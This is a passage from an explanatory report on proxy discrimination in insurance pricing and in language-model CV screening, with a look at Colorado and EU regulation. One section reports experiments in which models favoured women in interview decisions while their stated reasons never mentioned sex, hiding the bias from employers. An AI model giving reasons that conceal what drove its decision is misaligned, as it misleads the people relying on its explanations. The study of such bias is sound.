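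In Richman's real car insurance data, the three kinds of price were about equally accurate at predicting claims, and the differences were even smaller on records not used to train the network. Richman explains that the price changes of over 5% had little effect on accuracy because they affected few people and individual claims are very noisy. An insurer can therefore lose little on average even when prices change noticeably for a small group of customers.

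### Equal treatment and equal averages

Oxera's engine example showed that averaging out can leave a gap between men's and women's average prices. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) argue in *What is fair?* that removing proxy effects and equalising averages are separate aims, and that achieving one does not achieve the other.

In one of their examples, half the customers are women, with an average age of 35, and half are men, with an average age of 45. A customer's expected claims equal their age, plus 20 for women between 20 and 40, who may have pregnancy costs, and minus 10 for men. To equalise the averages, the insurer can add five years to every woman's age and subtract five from every man's, so that both sexes have the same age distribution. It then fits its prices to the adjusted ages. The example gives the following prices.

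| Pricing method | Woman aged 35 | Man aged 35 | Average woman | Average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex used | 55 | 25 | 47.5 | 35.0 |
| Averaging out | 40 | 40 | 36.2 | 43.0 |
| Adjusted ages | 45 | 35 | 41.2 | 41.2 |

Averaging out sex charges the two 35-year-olds the same, but women now pay less on average because they are younger. Adjusting the ages closes that gap, but the 35-year-old woman then pays 10 more than the 35-year-old man, which is direct discrimination and breaches the European ban.

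The insurer could instead adjust the finished prices, as the barycentre model described earlier does, but the results are hard to defend. In the example, women aged 30 and 50 both have expected claims of 50, the younger because of pregnancy and the older because of age. Both would get the same reduction, although the older woman has no pregnancy costs to share.

Equalising can predict claims better than omission because it uses sex. In this example the average squared error was 197 for omission, 218 for averaging out and 163 for equalising, which adjusted the ages. But when the researchers swapped the ages so that the women were older, the error was 291 for equalising and still 197 for omission. The size of the adjustment also depends on each insurer's customers. One company might add five years to a woman's age and another two, and neither could easily explain its adjustment to her.

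Lindholm and colleagues conclude that equal averages are not a reasonable requirement for insurance, but they still want insurers to monitor the averages because detailed behavioural data can be correlated with a protected attribute. Driving at night predicts accidents, for example, but whether people drive at night can depend on where they live and what shifts they work, which may reflect past discrimination in housing and employment. A price could contain no proxy effect and still pass on the effects of that discrimination.

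### The choice of weights and of causal paths

Averaging out removes the information that other factors carry about sex, whatever weights the insurer uses, as long as they are the same for everyone. But in the smoking data, the weights can move the surcharge on smokers anywhere from 5%, if the insurer prices everyone as a man, to 13%, if it prices everyone as a woman. Correcting the total by a fixed percentage does not change the surcharge. Two insurers with identical views of the risk could therefore charge different smoking surcharges because one has more female customers. A regulator could avoid this by setting the weights for the whole market, but some insurers' totals would then need larger corrections.

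Deciding which of the routes from sex to claims should count is harder. In the smoking example, sex affects claims directly and also through smoking, since women smoke more. Averaging out with the portfolio's own weights estimates the effect of changing a customer's smoking status and nothing else. This removes the link by which smoking reveals sex, but women still pay the higher price for smokers more often than men, which few people would object to. Suppose instead that couples usually insure the car in the husband's name, so that wives who drive just as carefully build up shorter no-claims records. If the length of the record predicts claims among women and among men, averaging out leaves the no-claims discount in place, and women still get smaller discounts.

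Causal approaches require someone to draw these routes and decide which are acceptable. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, cite Côté and colleagues and Araiza Iturria and colleagues as examples of work that centres on causal structure, but their own definition doesn't use it. They argue in *What is fair?* that insurers rarely know the causes well enough, because unrecorded influences such as a driver's health or state of mind also affect accidents, and that many correlations only reflect who buys from a particular company.

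This is a good reason not to require a full causal diagram for setting prices, but it does not settle which routes are acceptable. Averaging out leaves every permitted factor its own effect, so it allows the route through no-claims records as well as the one through smoking. A legislator who objects to the route through no-claims records would have to restrict that factor separately or require insurers to justify it.

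### Measuring proxy effects in a finished model

A regulator may want to know how strong the proxy effects are in prices that a company already charges. *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* proposes a score between 0 and 1 that works for any set of prices, however the insurer produced them. It compares the prices with the closest set that contains no proxy effect:

score = smallest variance of [price − c − a × p(x, man) − b × p(x, woman)] ÷ variance of price

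Here p(x, man) and p(x, woman) are a customer's expected cost as a man and as a woman. The regulator looks for the fixed amount c and the weights a and b that reproduce the prices most closely. Neither weight may be negative, and their sum may not exceed 1. The score is the share of the variation in prices that this fit leaves unexplained.

In the first engine example, the surcharge was £140 and the engine's own effect was £100, so the score is the square of 40/140, or 8%. The score is 100% in the example where insurers priced on the driver's weight, which had no effect on accidents. The paper also divides the score among the factors and calculates how far each customer's price is from the closest proxy-free price. A regulator could use these results to see which variable is responsible and who pays for it.

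The score can look reassuringly low. In the smoking data, about 70% of the surcharge under omission is a proxy effect, but the score is only 25%. Part of the difference comes from squaring. The rest comes from the rule that the regulator must use the weights most favourable to the insurer. Here those weights price everyone as a woman, because smoking matters more for women. With the portfolio's own mix of men and women, the score would be 49%.

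The score also misses some proxy effects that make a price difference too small. If a large engine adds £100 to costs but omitting sex reduces the surcharge to £60, weights that add up to 0.6 reproduce the prices exactly and the score is zero. In Abootalebi and colleagues' European portfolio, for example, omitting sex made the discount for an important category too small. With many factors the score would usually detect something, but a regulator should not read a zero as proof that there is no proxy effect.

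Calculating the score requires customers' sex and a good model of their claims, so an outsider with only a list of prices cannot calculate it. The test described earlier from *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, which looks for a shift in the weights, also requires customers' sex. The paper describes another test that depends less on the choice of model, but it can only establish that proxy discrimination is possible and cannot measure how much there is.

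Some American regulatory frameworks let insurers infer a protected attribute they have not recorded. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines how treating inferred race as recorded race affects an audit. The same problem can arise with sex. If an auditor guesses sex from first names and gets 10% of men and 10% of women wrong, in a portfolio with equal numbers of each, the measured gap between their average prices shrinks by a fifth. An audit based on guesses can therefore make an insurer's prices look fairer than they are.

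Researchers are still proposing new pricing rules. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) compares one such rule with omission and averaging out in a simulated example where men are the riskier group. For customers whose other characteristics make them risky enough, the new rule's price exceeds even the price for men. Before the total is corrected, averaging out cannot do this, because an average lies between the man's price and the woman's. An insurer would struggle to explain to a high-risk woman why she pays more under a unisex rule than she would if priced as a man.

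There is no public evidence that any insurer sets its premiums by averaging out the protected attribute. Richman, who worked on the method, thought in 2022 that competition made this unlikely without regulation, for much the same reason that Oxera called averaged prices unsustainable. Regulators have done more about testing than about pricing. New York's insurance regulator requires companies to show that their variables do not act as unlawful proxies, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* interprets such proxy use as something a shift in the weights could reveal. An insurer that failed such a test could drop a variable instead of averaging out the protected attribute.

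## Language models that screen job applicants without being told their sex

An insurer that may not price on sex can delete one field from its data. An employer can likewise remove the name from a CV, but a language model that screens applicants still processes the rest of the text. Employers use these models, which are trained on huge amounts of writing to predict and produce text, to score CVs and draw up shortlists. Unlike an insurer, an employer usually hasn't fitted the model to records of the outcome it wants to predict. These differences make hiring a useful test of how far the lesson from insurance applies to other fields.

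### Clues to sex in a CV without a name

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) produced 100 nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. Language models then guessed each applicant's sex, with F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.98. F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5.

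The models inferred sex from several clues combined. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.47 when the CV listed only languages, 0.77 when it also included activities, 0.86 with volunteering added, and 0.98 with hobbies as well. Weak clues add up in the same way in an insurer's model. The CV clues were deliberate stereotypes, though, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women, so ordinary CVs probably reveal less. Human readers did about as well as the models.

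An employer could delete the hobbies without losing much useful information. Other clues, such as a degree from a women's college or a career break to look after children, are part of the education and work history that a recruiter needs to see. Even the choice of ordinary words can reveal sex. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several language models write German CVs from 30 real applicant profiles, each combined with 40 different names. They then deleted the names and contact details and replaced masculine and feminine job titles with a common form. A simple statistical model that counted words could still reliably identify the CVs written for a woman's name, because the language models had used slightly different neutral words for men and women.

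The profiles were identical, so the language models had added the clues. An applicant who gives a chatbot their name and asks it to polish a CV may get back one with similar clues and not know it. The experiment does not show that a screening model would act on such clues, because the researchers trained their word counter specifically to find them.

### Interview decisions when the model knows the applicant's sex

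Most hiring experiments leave sex visible and measure whether it changes the decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the name and pronouns on up to 120 IT workers' CVs and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every request included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In the realistic version, they added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page.

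The paper's main text concentrates on race. The table gives the results for sex, averaged over the four instructions using figures from the paper's appendix. Positive figures are the percentage points by which women's interview rate exceeded men's. The last column shows the effect of an edit to the model's internal workings, explained below. The researchers applied this edit only to the four open models.

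| Model | Simple request | With Meta's description | With Meta's description, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 6.1 | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 4.9 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 2.6 | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The paper reports that instructions kept bias near zero in the simple setting, but for sex this is true of six of these models and not of GPT-4o. Adding Meta's description widened the gap in every model except Gemma-2, always in women's favour. Removing the passages about diversity from the description made little difference.

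The gap was larger, averaging 7.8 points for both GPT-4o and Gemini, when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates and to give brief reasons. With one instruction, Gemini chose 50% of the women and 36% of the men, although that instruction warned against favouring any group. Results for a single instruction are noisy, since a gap of five points amounts to about a dozen decisions, but their direction was very consistent. In the cases with significant bias that the researchers checked, none of the models' stated reasons mentioned race or sex, so an employer who read them would not have noticed the bias.

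Which sex a model favours can depend on its generation. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 48,048 pairs of male and female candidates on each of 13 models, using real advertisements for entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured men by 1.9 percentage points. Ten later models favoured women by 0.2 to 5.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant difference. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's more selective test.

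Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, traced the advantage for women to post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Across 177 occupations, post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. In ten models compared before and after post-training, the advantage grew about fivefold. But the models had barely responded to anything in the CV before that stage, and the weight they gave qualifications also grew three- to fivefold. Relative to qualifications, sex became at most about one and a half times as important as it had been before post-training.

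Which sex a model favours also seems to depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions. The average estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions, whichever model they used and whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior one. An employer that tested only interview decisions could miss a pay gap in the opposite direction.

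### Whether the rest of the CV stands in for sex

These experiments are like submitting the same insurance application under a man's name and a woman's name. They can detect direct discrimination but not proxies. For example, in a Japanese study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), removing the name eliminated almost all of the advantage for women, but no other result was possible because the male and female CVs were then identical.

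Tan and colleagues came closer to testing proxies because their CVs had no names and differed in activities and hobbies. When models scored the CVs one at a time, male versions ranked about one place higher, among the eight combinations of sex and ethnicity, than female versions of the same ethnicity. When models instead compared each CV with one that lacked these details, men did better among Chinese and Caucasian applicants, and women did better among Indian and Malay applicants.

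If the scoring result holds more widely, an employer that deleted names could replace a small advantage for women with a small advantage for men. It is unclear whether the models responded to the applicant's probable sex or to the activities themselves, since a robotics club may suggest useful skills. The ranking was similar for jobs dominated by men and by women, but this is only partial evidence that the models weren't responding to the activities themselves, because technical skills can help in both kinds of job.

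Keita and colleagues separated the two influences more clearly in a second experiment with 300 CVs. They varied the name and pronouns independently of the wording, which was typical of descriptions of either men (such as "technical lead") or women (such as "people manager"). The masculine wording raised the estimated salary by 1.0% to 2.9% in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role when the name and pronouns were held fixed. A man's name and pronouns raised it significantly in only four of the eight when the wording was held fixed.

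This resembles the test of putting sex back into an insurer's model. The CV already stated the applicant's sex, yet its wording still affected the salary. By that test, the wording had an influence beyond revealing sex, perhaps because technical leads earn more. Repeating the experiment without names and pronouns would measure the proxy effect, which is any increase in the wording's influence when sex is hidden.

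### Editing a model's internal representation of sex

An employer with access to a model's internal workings can try to stop it from using clues to an applicant's sex, instead of deleting them from the CV. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers. Together, these numbers contain information such as the applicant's occupation or sex. A direction is a fixed set of weights on the numbers, and the weighted sum is a reading along that direction. Karvonen and Marks removed sex from the model's representations in four steps, and did the same for race.

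1. They ran short artificial texts about men and women through the model and averaged the numbers at each layer for each sex.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each difference by how much that number normally varies, and scaled the result to a length of one. This gave the direction for sex.
3. They calculated the average reading along this direction for each sex and took the midpoint.
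4. While the model read a CV, they moved every reading along the direction to that midpoint, at every layer.

In symbols, if v is the list of numbers, u the direction and b the midpoint, the edit is:

new v = v − (v·u − b) × u

The reading is v·u. If texts about men average 3 and texts about women average −1, the midpoint is 1. Two CVs with readings of 2.5 and −2 would both move to 1, while everything at right angles to the direction would stay the same. As with averaging out in insurance, everyone gets the same neutral value.

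The edit reduced the average gap in three of the four open models, and the fourth had almost no gap to begin with. The paper's statement that bias was always below 2.5% applies only to averages over the four instructions. In Gemma-3 12B, women still led by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 points with another, and these gaps largely cancelled out in the average.

The edit also raised that model's overall interview rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but this cannot explain them fully, because with one instruction men's rate rose from 48% to 72% and women's from 51% to 73%, both far above either old rate. The same model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points, while the other models lost about one point or less.

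The researchers also tested the edit on indirect clues, but only for race. When a nameless CV listed membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, Mistral's interview rate was on average 7.6 points higher than when it listed a mostly white college's network. The edit nearly eliminated that difference, even though the researchers had found the direction for race using other texts. A similar test for sex, using a women's college or a career break, would be more relevant to anonymous screening than the name test.

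### How information about sex survives the edit

*LEACE* (2023), a related method, makes the average representations of two groups identical while changing the representations as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this mathematically guarantees that no linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, can predict the group better than making the same guess for everyone. The guarantee holds for the data used to fit the formula but not necessarily for new data. Karvonen and Marks's edit lacks even this guarantee, because the rescaling in its second step generally turns the direction away from the difference between the two averages.

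Sex can be easy to recover from a reading even when men and women have the same average. Suppose that half the men have a reading of −1 and half have +1, while every woman has 0. Both sexes average 0, so a weighted sum can't separate them, but a rule that checks whether the reading is near zero identifies everyone's sex. Language models can learn such rules. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that two nonlinear classifiers still predicted the gender associated with a word with over 90% accuracy after the linear information was removed.

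A second problem arises when sex is correlated with something the employer legitimately wants to know. He and colleagues prove that equalising the overall averages for men and women must either destroy the linear information about that quality or leave sex readable among people who share it. Suppose that 70% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have engineering experience, and that the model represents only experience and sex. The only linear reading of experience with the same average for both sexes gives 1 for experience and subtracts 0.4 for being a man. An experienced woman then scores 1.0 and an experienced man 0.6, while an inexperienced woman scores 0 and an inexperienced man −0.4. Both sexes average 0.3, but equally experienced men and women get different scores. Equalising men's and women's average insurance premiums had the same drawback.

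He and colleagues found this pattern in models that process face photographs and chest X-rays, and have not tested it on CVs. They correct for it by equalising the averages separately among people with the same value of the wanted quality. In hiring, that would require knowing which applicants would do the job well, which is what the employer is trying to find out.

Stronger methods try to remove nonlinear information too. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to compress a representation until it is independent of sex, and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the person's sex. If the rebuilding is perfect, the compressed version has lost only the information about sex. The proof assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of sex. When the two are related, as they are in most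 careers, the paper acknowledges that it may be impossible to erase sex completely and preserve everything else. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) likewise finds that strong erasure often means neutralising a large part of the representation, which can make it less useful.

### Judging a hiring model without claims data

As in insurance, hiding sex from a model does not remove other information that indicates it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when they exclude protected attributes, and that vendors' claims to have reduced bias often lack evidence.

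The analogy with insurance does not predict the size or direction of the effect. In insurance, the proxy effect depends on how much more one sex costs than the other, which an insurer can estimate from claims. A general-purpose language model learned its associations from text and post-training, so no measured difference between men and women determines which sex it favours. That fits the experiments, in which the favoured sex varied with the model and the question.

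Employers also lack a good equivalent of claims data. An insurer can check, separately for men and women, whether powerful engines cause more expensive accidents. An employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. If past recruiters held women to a higher standard, the women they hired will tend to outperform the men, even if the applicants were equally good. Hiring records can't replace performance data, because they contain the recruiters' preferences. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts.

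*BiasLab* (2026) reports that the answers of ten models all leaned towards the view that candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others, though no published study was known to have tested this directly. Without such evidence, nobody can tell whether marking down a career break helps predict future work, as distance driven helps predict accidents, or mainly penalises women, as an occupation surcharge can penalise men. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether the models' inferences about men and women are accurate. An employer could imitate averaging out by scoring each CV once as a man's and once as a woman's, but would still have no outcomes for checking the weight given to everything else.

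## What Colorado and the European Union require of learned insurance models

Lawmakers who want to keep a protected attribute from influencing a learned model can forbid it as an input or test the model's outputs for signs of its influence. The EU's unisex rule mainly bans sex as an input. Anyone can check compliance by submitting the same application under a man's and a woman's name, but that check misses proxy effects. Colorado passed a law in 2021 that relies on testing outputs. Such tests can find proxy effects, but they require data on the protected attribute and a decision about how large a difference is too large, and Colorado has had trouble with both.

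### Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination

Colorado's *Senate Bill 21-169*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2021, forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. It covers marketing, pricing, claims handling and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms). It mainly targets the external consumer data that insurers use to supplement traditional information about a customer, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, home ownership, education and occupation.

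Under the law, using such data, or a model built on them, is unfair discrimination if the data correlate with a protected attribute, their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for a group, and that outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. Using a credit score that raises one ethnic group's premiums is therefore lawful if the increase is reasonably in line with claims.

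The last condition is ambiguous for proxies because the statute does not specify what a surcharge should be compared with. The hypothetical young plasterers described earlier cost 5% more than other drivers of the same age and sex, but 19% more than the average young driver because most of them are men. An insurer that adds 19% can show that the surcharge matches plasterers' losses. If that satisfies the condition, an accurate model can never break the law through a proxy effect. But if the surcharge should reflect only what the job itself adds to costs, 14 of the 19 points are excessive.

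Colorado also makes a specific exception for sex. An older provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 10-3-1104*, lets insurers classify customers by sex or marital status if the classification is "justified by actuarial statistics", and the 2021 law expressly leaves that provision unchanged. A Colorado car insurer with suitable statistics can therefore openly charge young men more than young women, although sex is a protected attribute.

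Outsiders will find it hard to learn what the law has changed. It treats the documents that insurers submit as trade secrets and bars their use in private lawsuits, though the commissioner may publish aggregated data. The legislature required the insurance regulator to report each year on any price changes the law had caused, but that requirement expired on 1 July 2025, before the detailed rules covered car insurance.

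### A governance rule without a test

Colorado's insurance regulator, the Division of Insurance, began with a governance rule for life insurers, which took effect on 14 November 2023. The Division's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the rule to car and health insurers from 15 October 2025.

An insurer that uses external data must have its board or a board committee oversee how it manages the risk of discrimination. It must keep an inventory of its data sources and models, monitor the models for performance drift, document how it chooses vendors, and review this risk management every year. An officer signs an annual report of no more than ten pages. Insurers that use no external data, and no models based on them, only have to attest to that.

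For car insurers, the regulation's examples of external data include telematics but not occupation, although the statute includes occupation. For sex, the reverse would make more sense, because occupation looks much more like a proxy for sex than distance driven does. The regulation's list isn't exhaustive, so occupation may still count as external data.

More importantly, insurers only have to look for unfair discrimination "with respect to race". In April 2025, the division proposed removing those words. This would have extended the framework to sex and the other protected attributes, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Takes Next Steps to Expand AI-Related Governance* (2025). The adopted regulation kept the words. The division also dropped a proposal that insurers document an evaluation of their external data for bias, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves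 Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025).

Insurers must describe in their annual reports any testing they do under the division's requirements, but the division has not adopted any testing requirements. On 10 June 2026 it reissued a bulletin that excuses life, car and health insurers from this part of the report until it adopts some (ResourcePro, *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*). The rest of the regulation still applies.

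In May 2026 Colorado also replaced its general law on artificial intelligence with Senate Bill 26-189. The new law covers automated decisions about insurance, including prices, but Holland & Knight (2026) note that it makes special accommodations for insurers. The law voids contract clauses that protect a company from paying for its own discriminatory use of automated decisions, which could matter to firms that sell scoring models to insurers.

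### How the draft test would work

On 28 September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance published *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which sets out the steps of a draft test for life insurers.

1. The insurer estimates whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white, from their name and address.
2. It uses regressions to compare approval rates and premiums per $1,000 of cover between white applicants and each other group. It may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, sex and tobacco use.
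3. It stops if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they are below five percentage points for approvals and 5% for premiums.
4. Otherwise, it fits two regressions containing all its rating factors, one with estimated ethnicity and one without. If the weight on any external variable differs between them, the draft deems that variable unfairly discriminatory and the insurer must correct the problem.

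The one test Colorado's insurance division has drafted covers only ethnicity, with sex as an optional control. Life insurers normally know their customers' sex and could test for its effects without estimating it, but the draft does not require them to, so Colorado's rules don't require a test for sex in practice.

The last step looks like the test described earlier, in which a regulator adds the protected attribute back into the model and checks whether the other weights change. That suggests the division wanted to compare a surcharge with what the factor itself adds to costs. But the draft applies the regressions to premiums instead of the claims the test requires.

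The first engine example shows why. Omitting sex raised the surcharge for a large engine from £100 to £140. If an auditor regresses claims on engine size and then adds sex, the engine's weight falls from £140 to £100, which reveals the proxy effect. If the auditor regresses premiums, the weight is £140 both times, because the insurer charges everyone with a large engine £140 more. An insurer with a simple additive tariff would pass this step however strong its proxies were. (The Munich researchers could work with premiums because their German insurer still priced on sex.)

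With a more complicated tariff, the regression would not fit the premiums exactly, and adding ethnicity would probably shift most weights a little. The draft sets no minimum for this shift, so an insurer that reached this step could fail because the auditor's regression was too simple. A better version would use claims, allow for statistical error and set a minimum shift.

### Errors from estimating ethnicity

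Senate Bill 21-169 does not require insurers to ask customers about protected attributes, which is why the draft relies on estimates. The method it prescribes, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), starts with the ethnic make-up of people who share a surname, then adjusts for first name and place:

P(group | surname, first name, place) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(first name | group) × P(place | group)

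Suppose that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, but a white person is three times as likely as a Black person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The two scores are 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 for Black and 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 1.5 for white, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40%. If the insurer has to choose one group, it counts the applicant as white.

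The law firm Debevoise warns that BIFSG brings "a significant error rate" into the analysis but gives no figure. A test's accuracy depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their rate. Random errors make the gap between two groups look smaller, as in the earlier example of guessing sex from first names. BIFSG's errors are not random, because it uses people's addresses and many insurers also price on location.

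Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of Black and white customers and charges $1,200 in one district and $1,000 in another. If 70% of its Black customers and 30% of its white customers live in the more expensive district, Black customers pay $80 more on average than white customers. The table shows the gap an auditor would find using different methods of assigning ethnicity.

| How the auditor assigns ethnicity | Customers in the wrong group | Measured gap |
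|---|---|---|
| Customers' own answers | 0% | $80 |
| Estimates with random errors | 30% | $32 |
| Estimates from the district alone | 30% | $200 |

The average premium is $1,100, so a 5% threshold is $55. The true gap exceeds that, but random errors would bring the measured gap below the threshold, and the insurer would pass. An auditor using the district alone would measure a gap two and a half times the true one. BIFSG also uses names, so it should distort the gap less, but an auditor cannot assume it will understate the gap.

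### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the act, which lists the high-risk uses, includes AI systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not include car insurance, so these duties don't apply to a car-pricing model, however much data it uses.

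Leaving out car insurance has some logic, since losing health cover can do people more harm, and a medical history can reveal a person's sex more plainly than a car does. But the evidence of proxies for sex is strongest for young drivers, and they must buy insurance to drive.

Article 10 of the act sets the data rules for high-risk systems. The developer must examine its training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. An insurer that uses a high-risk system for life or health insurance must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

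The act sets no limit on price differences and does not define a proxy effect. Whether a developer must correct a proxy for sex therefore depends largely on whether the Gender Directive would treat it as indirect discrimination, which remains uncertain. In life insurance, the act's main addition to the unisex rule is a duty to look for such proxies.

That duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 but has not started. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. The duties for systems listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

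### Why sex is easier to test than ethnicity in Europe

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, forbids companies from processing "special categories" of personal data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex. An insurer that wants to record customers' sex for testing therefore needs only the kind of lawful reason it needs to record an address or a date of birth.

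Estimating ethnicity from names would not easily avoid the restriction, because Article 9 also covers data that reveal ethnic origin. A European version of Colorado's draft test would probably need an exception too.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, created an exception that let developers of high-risk systems process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Orrick notes that the 2026 amendments extend this legal basis. The European Commission had proposed opening it to systems outside the high-risk list, which would help a car insurer test for bias by ethnicity. A car insurer that wants to test for bias by sex doesn't need the exception, because sex is not a special category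 of data.

European insurers can therefore test for proxies for sex much more easily than for proxies for ethnicity, but neither the unisex rule nor the AI Act requires a car insurer to do so.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, partly addressed this gap in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* of August 2025. The opinion covers insurers' AI systems that the act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, so it applies to car pricing. It explains to supervisors how existing insurance law, which requires companies to treat customers fairly and control their risks, applies to insurers' use of AI. EIOPA expects insurers to take measures in proportion to the risk, including data governance, record keeping, human oversight and reasonable efforts to remove bias. A supervisor could cite the opinion when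 asking a car insurer about proxies for sex, but it creates no new legal duty and sets no threshold.

### One car-pricing model under three laws

Suppose that young men cost a car insurer €400 a year more than young women with the same car, job and mileage. The insurer trains a neural network without sex as an input, but the network reproduces 30% of the difference from the other data. The average young man then pays €120 more than the average young woman, on top of any difference due to the permitted factors' own effects.

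This model passes the name-change test, so under the EU's unisex rule a young man could claim only indirect discrimination. As with the surcharge on plasterers, the insurer would struggle to show that the €120 was necessary. But the customer cannot see the €120, because calculating it requires the insurer's claims records and its customers' sex. The model would therefore probably stay in use unless a supervisor investigated.

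The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would not apply. If the insurer used the same techniques to price term life insurance, the rules would apply from December 2027, and the developer would have to look for proxy effects of this kind.

Colorado's law would probably allow the model too, for a different reason. An insurer with good statistics may charge young men the whole $400 there, so a regulator could hardly call $120 excessive. The governance rule concerns race, so it would not require the insurer to look for the effect either. If the model instead reproduced a difference between ethnic groups, the insurer's framework would have to address it, and the draft test could flag the average price gap if the estimates of ethnicity were good enough.

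### Objections to testing

Faegre Drinker, which advises insurers, predicted that the proposed Colorado regulation would bring a "significant compliance lift" at short notice. The division then gave car and health insurers until July 2026 to prepare their frameworks, an extension of seven months. The statute requires the rules to give insurers a reasonable time to correct a model and to let them keep using data sources that the division has already cleared. These concessions address much of the complaint about deadlines, though a small company still has to document every model it uses.

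The complaint about unclear thresholds is stronger. "Reasonable correlation" doesn't specify a number for actuaries to use. The draft sets thresholds of 5% and five percentage points without justifying them, then treats any shift in a weight as unlawful. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Life Subcommittee Comments to Colorado on Proposed ACLI Regulation* concerns a testing rule that the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, drafted. That suggests the industry could accept some kind of test, even if it disliked the division's.

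Insurers also object that correcting a model makes it less accurate. Testing a model does not affect its accuracy, but removing a useful variable reduces it, and rivals that keep the variable could undercut the insurer. A rule that binds every insurer in the state reduces this problem, and Richman's results for ethnicity suggest that the average loss of accuracy may be small.

Consumer groups made their case before the dispute over testing began. In June 2021, the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative's *Support for SB21-169, Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination Practices in Insurance* urged the governor to sign the bill because insurers' practices might "perhaps inadvertently, perpetuate systemic racism". If the harm can be inadvertent, it is not enough for an insurer to delete the attribute in good faith, and somebody has to examine the results.

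This argument supports testing but does not answer the objection about errors in estimated ethnicity. Those errors are a good reason not to penalise an insurer automatically for crossing a threshold, but a weaker reason to have no test, because a regulator could investigate a large estimated gap further, perhaps with a sample of customers who volunteer their ethnicity. The objection matters little for sex, since insurers can ask customers directly. A test for proxies for sex would be more useful in the EU, which has forbidden insurers from pricing on sex since 2012, than in Colorado, which lets them do so openly.
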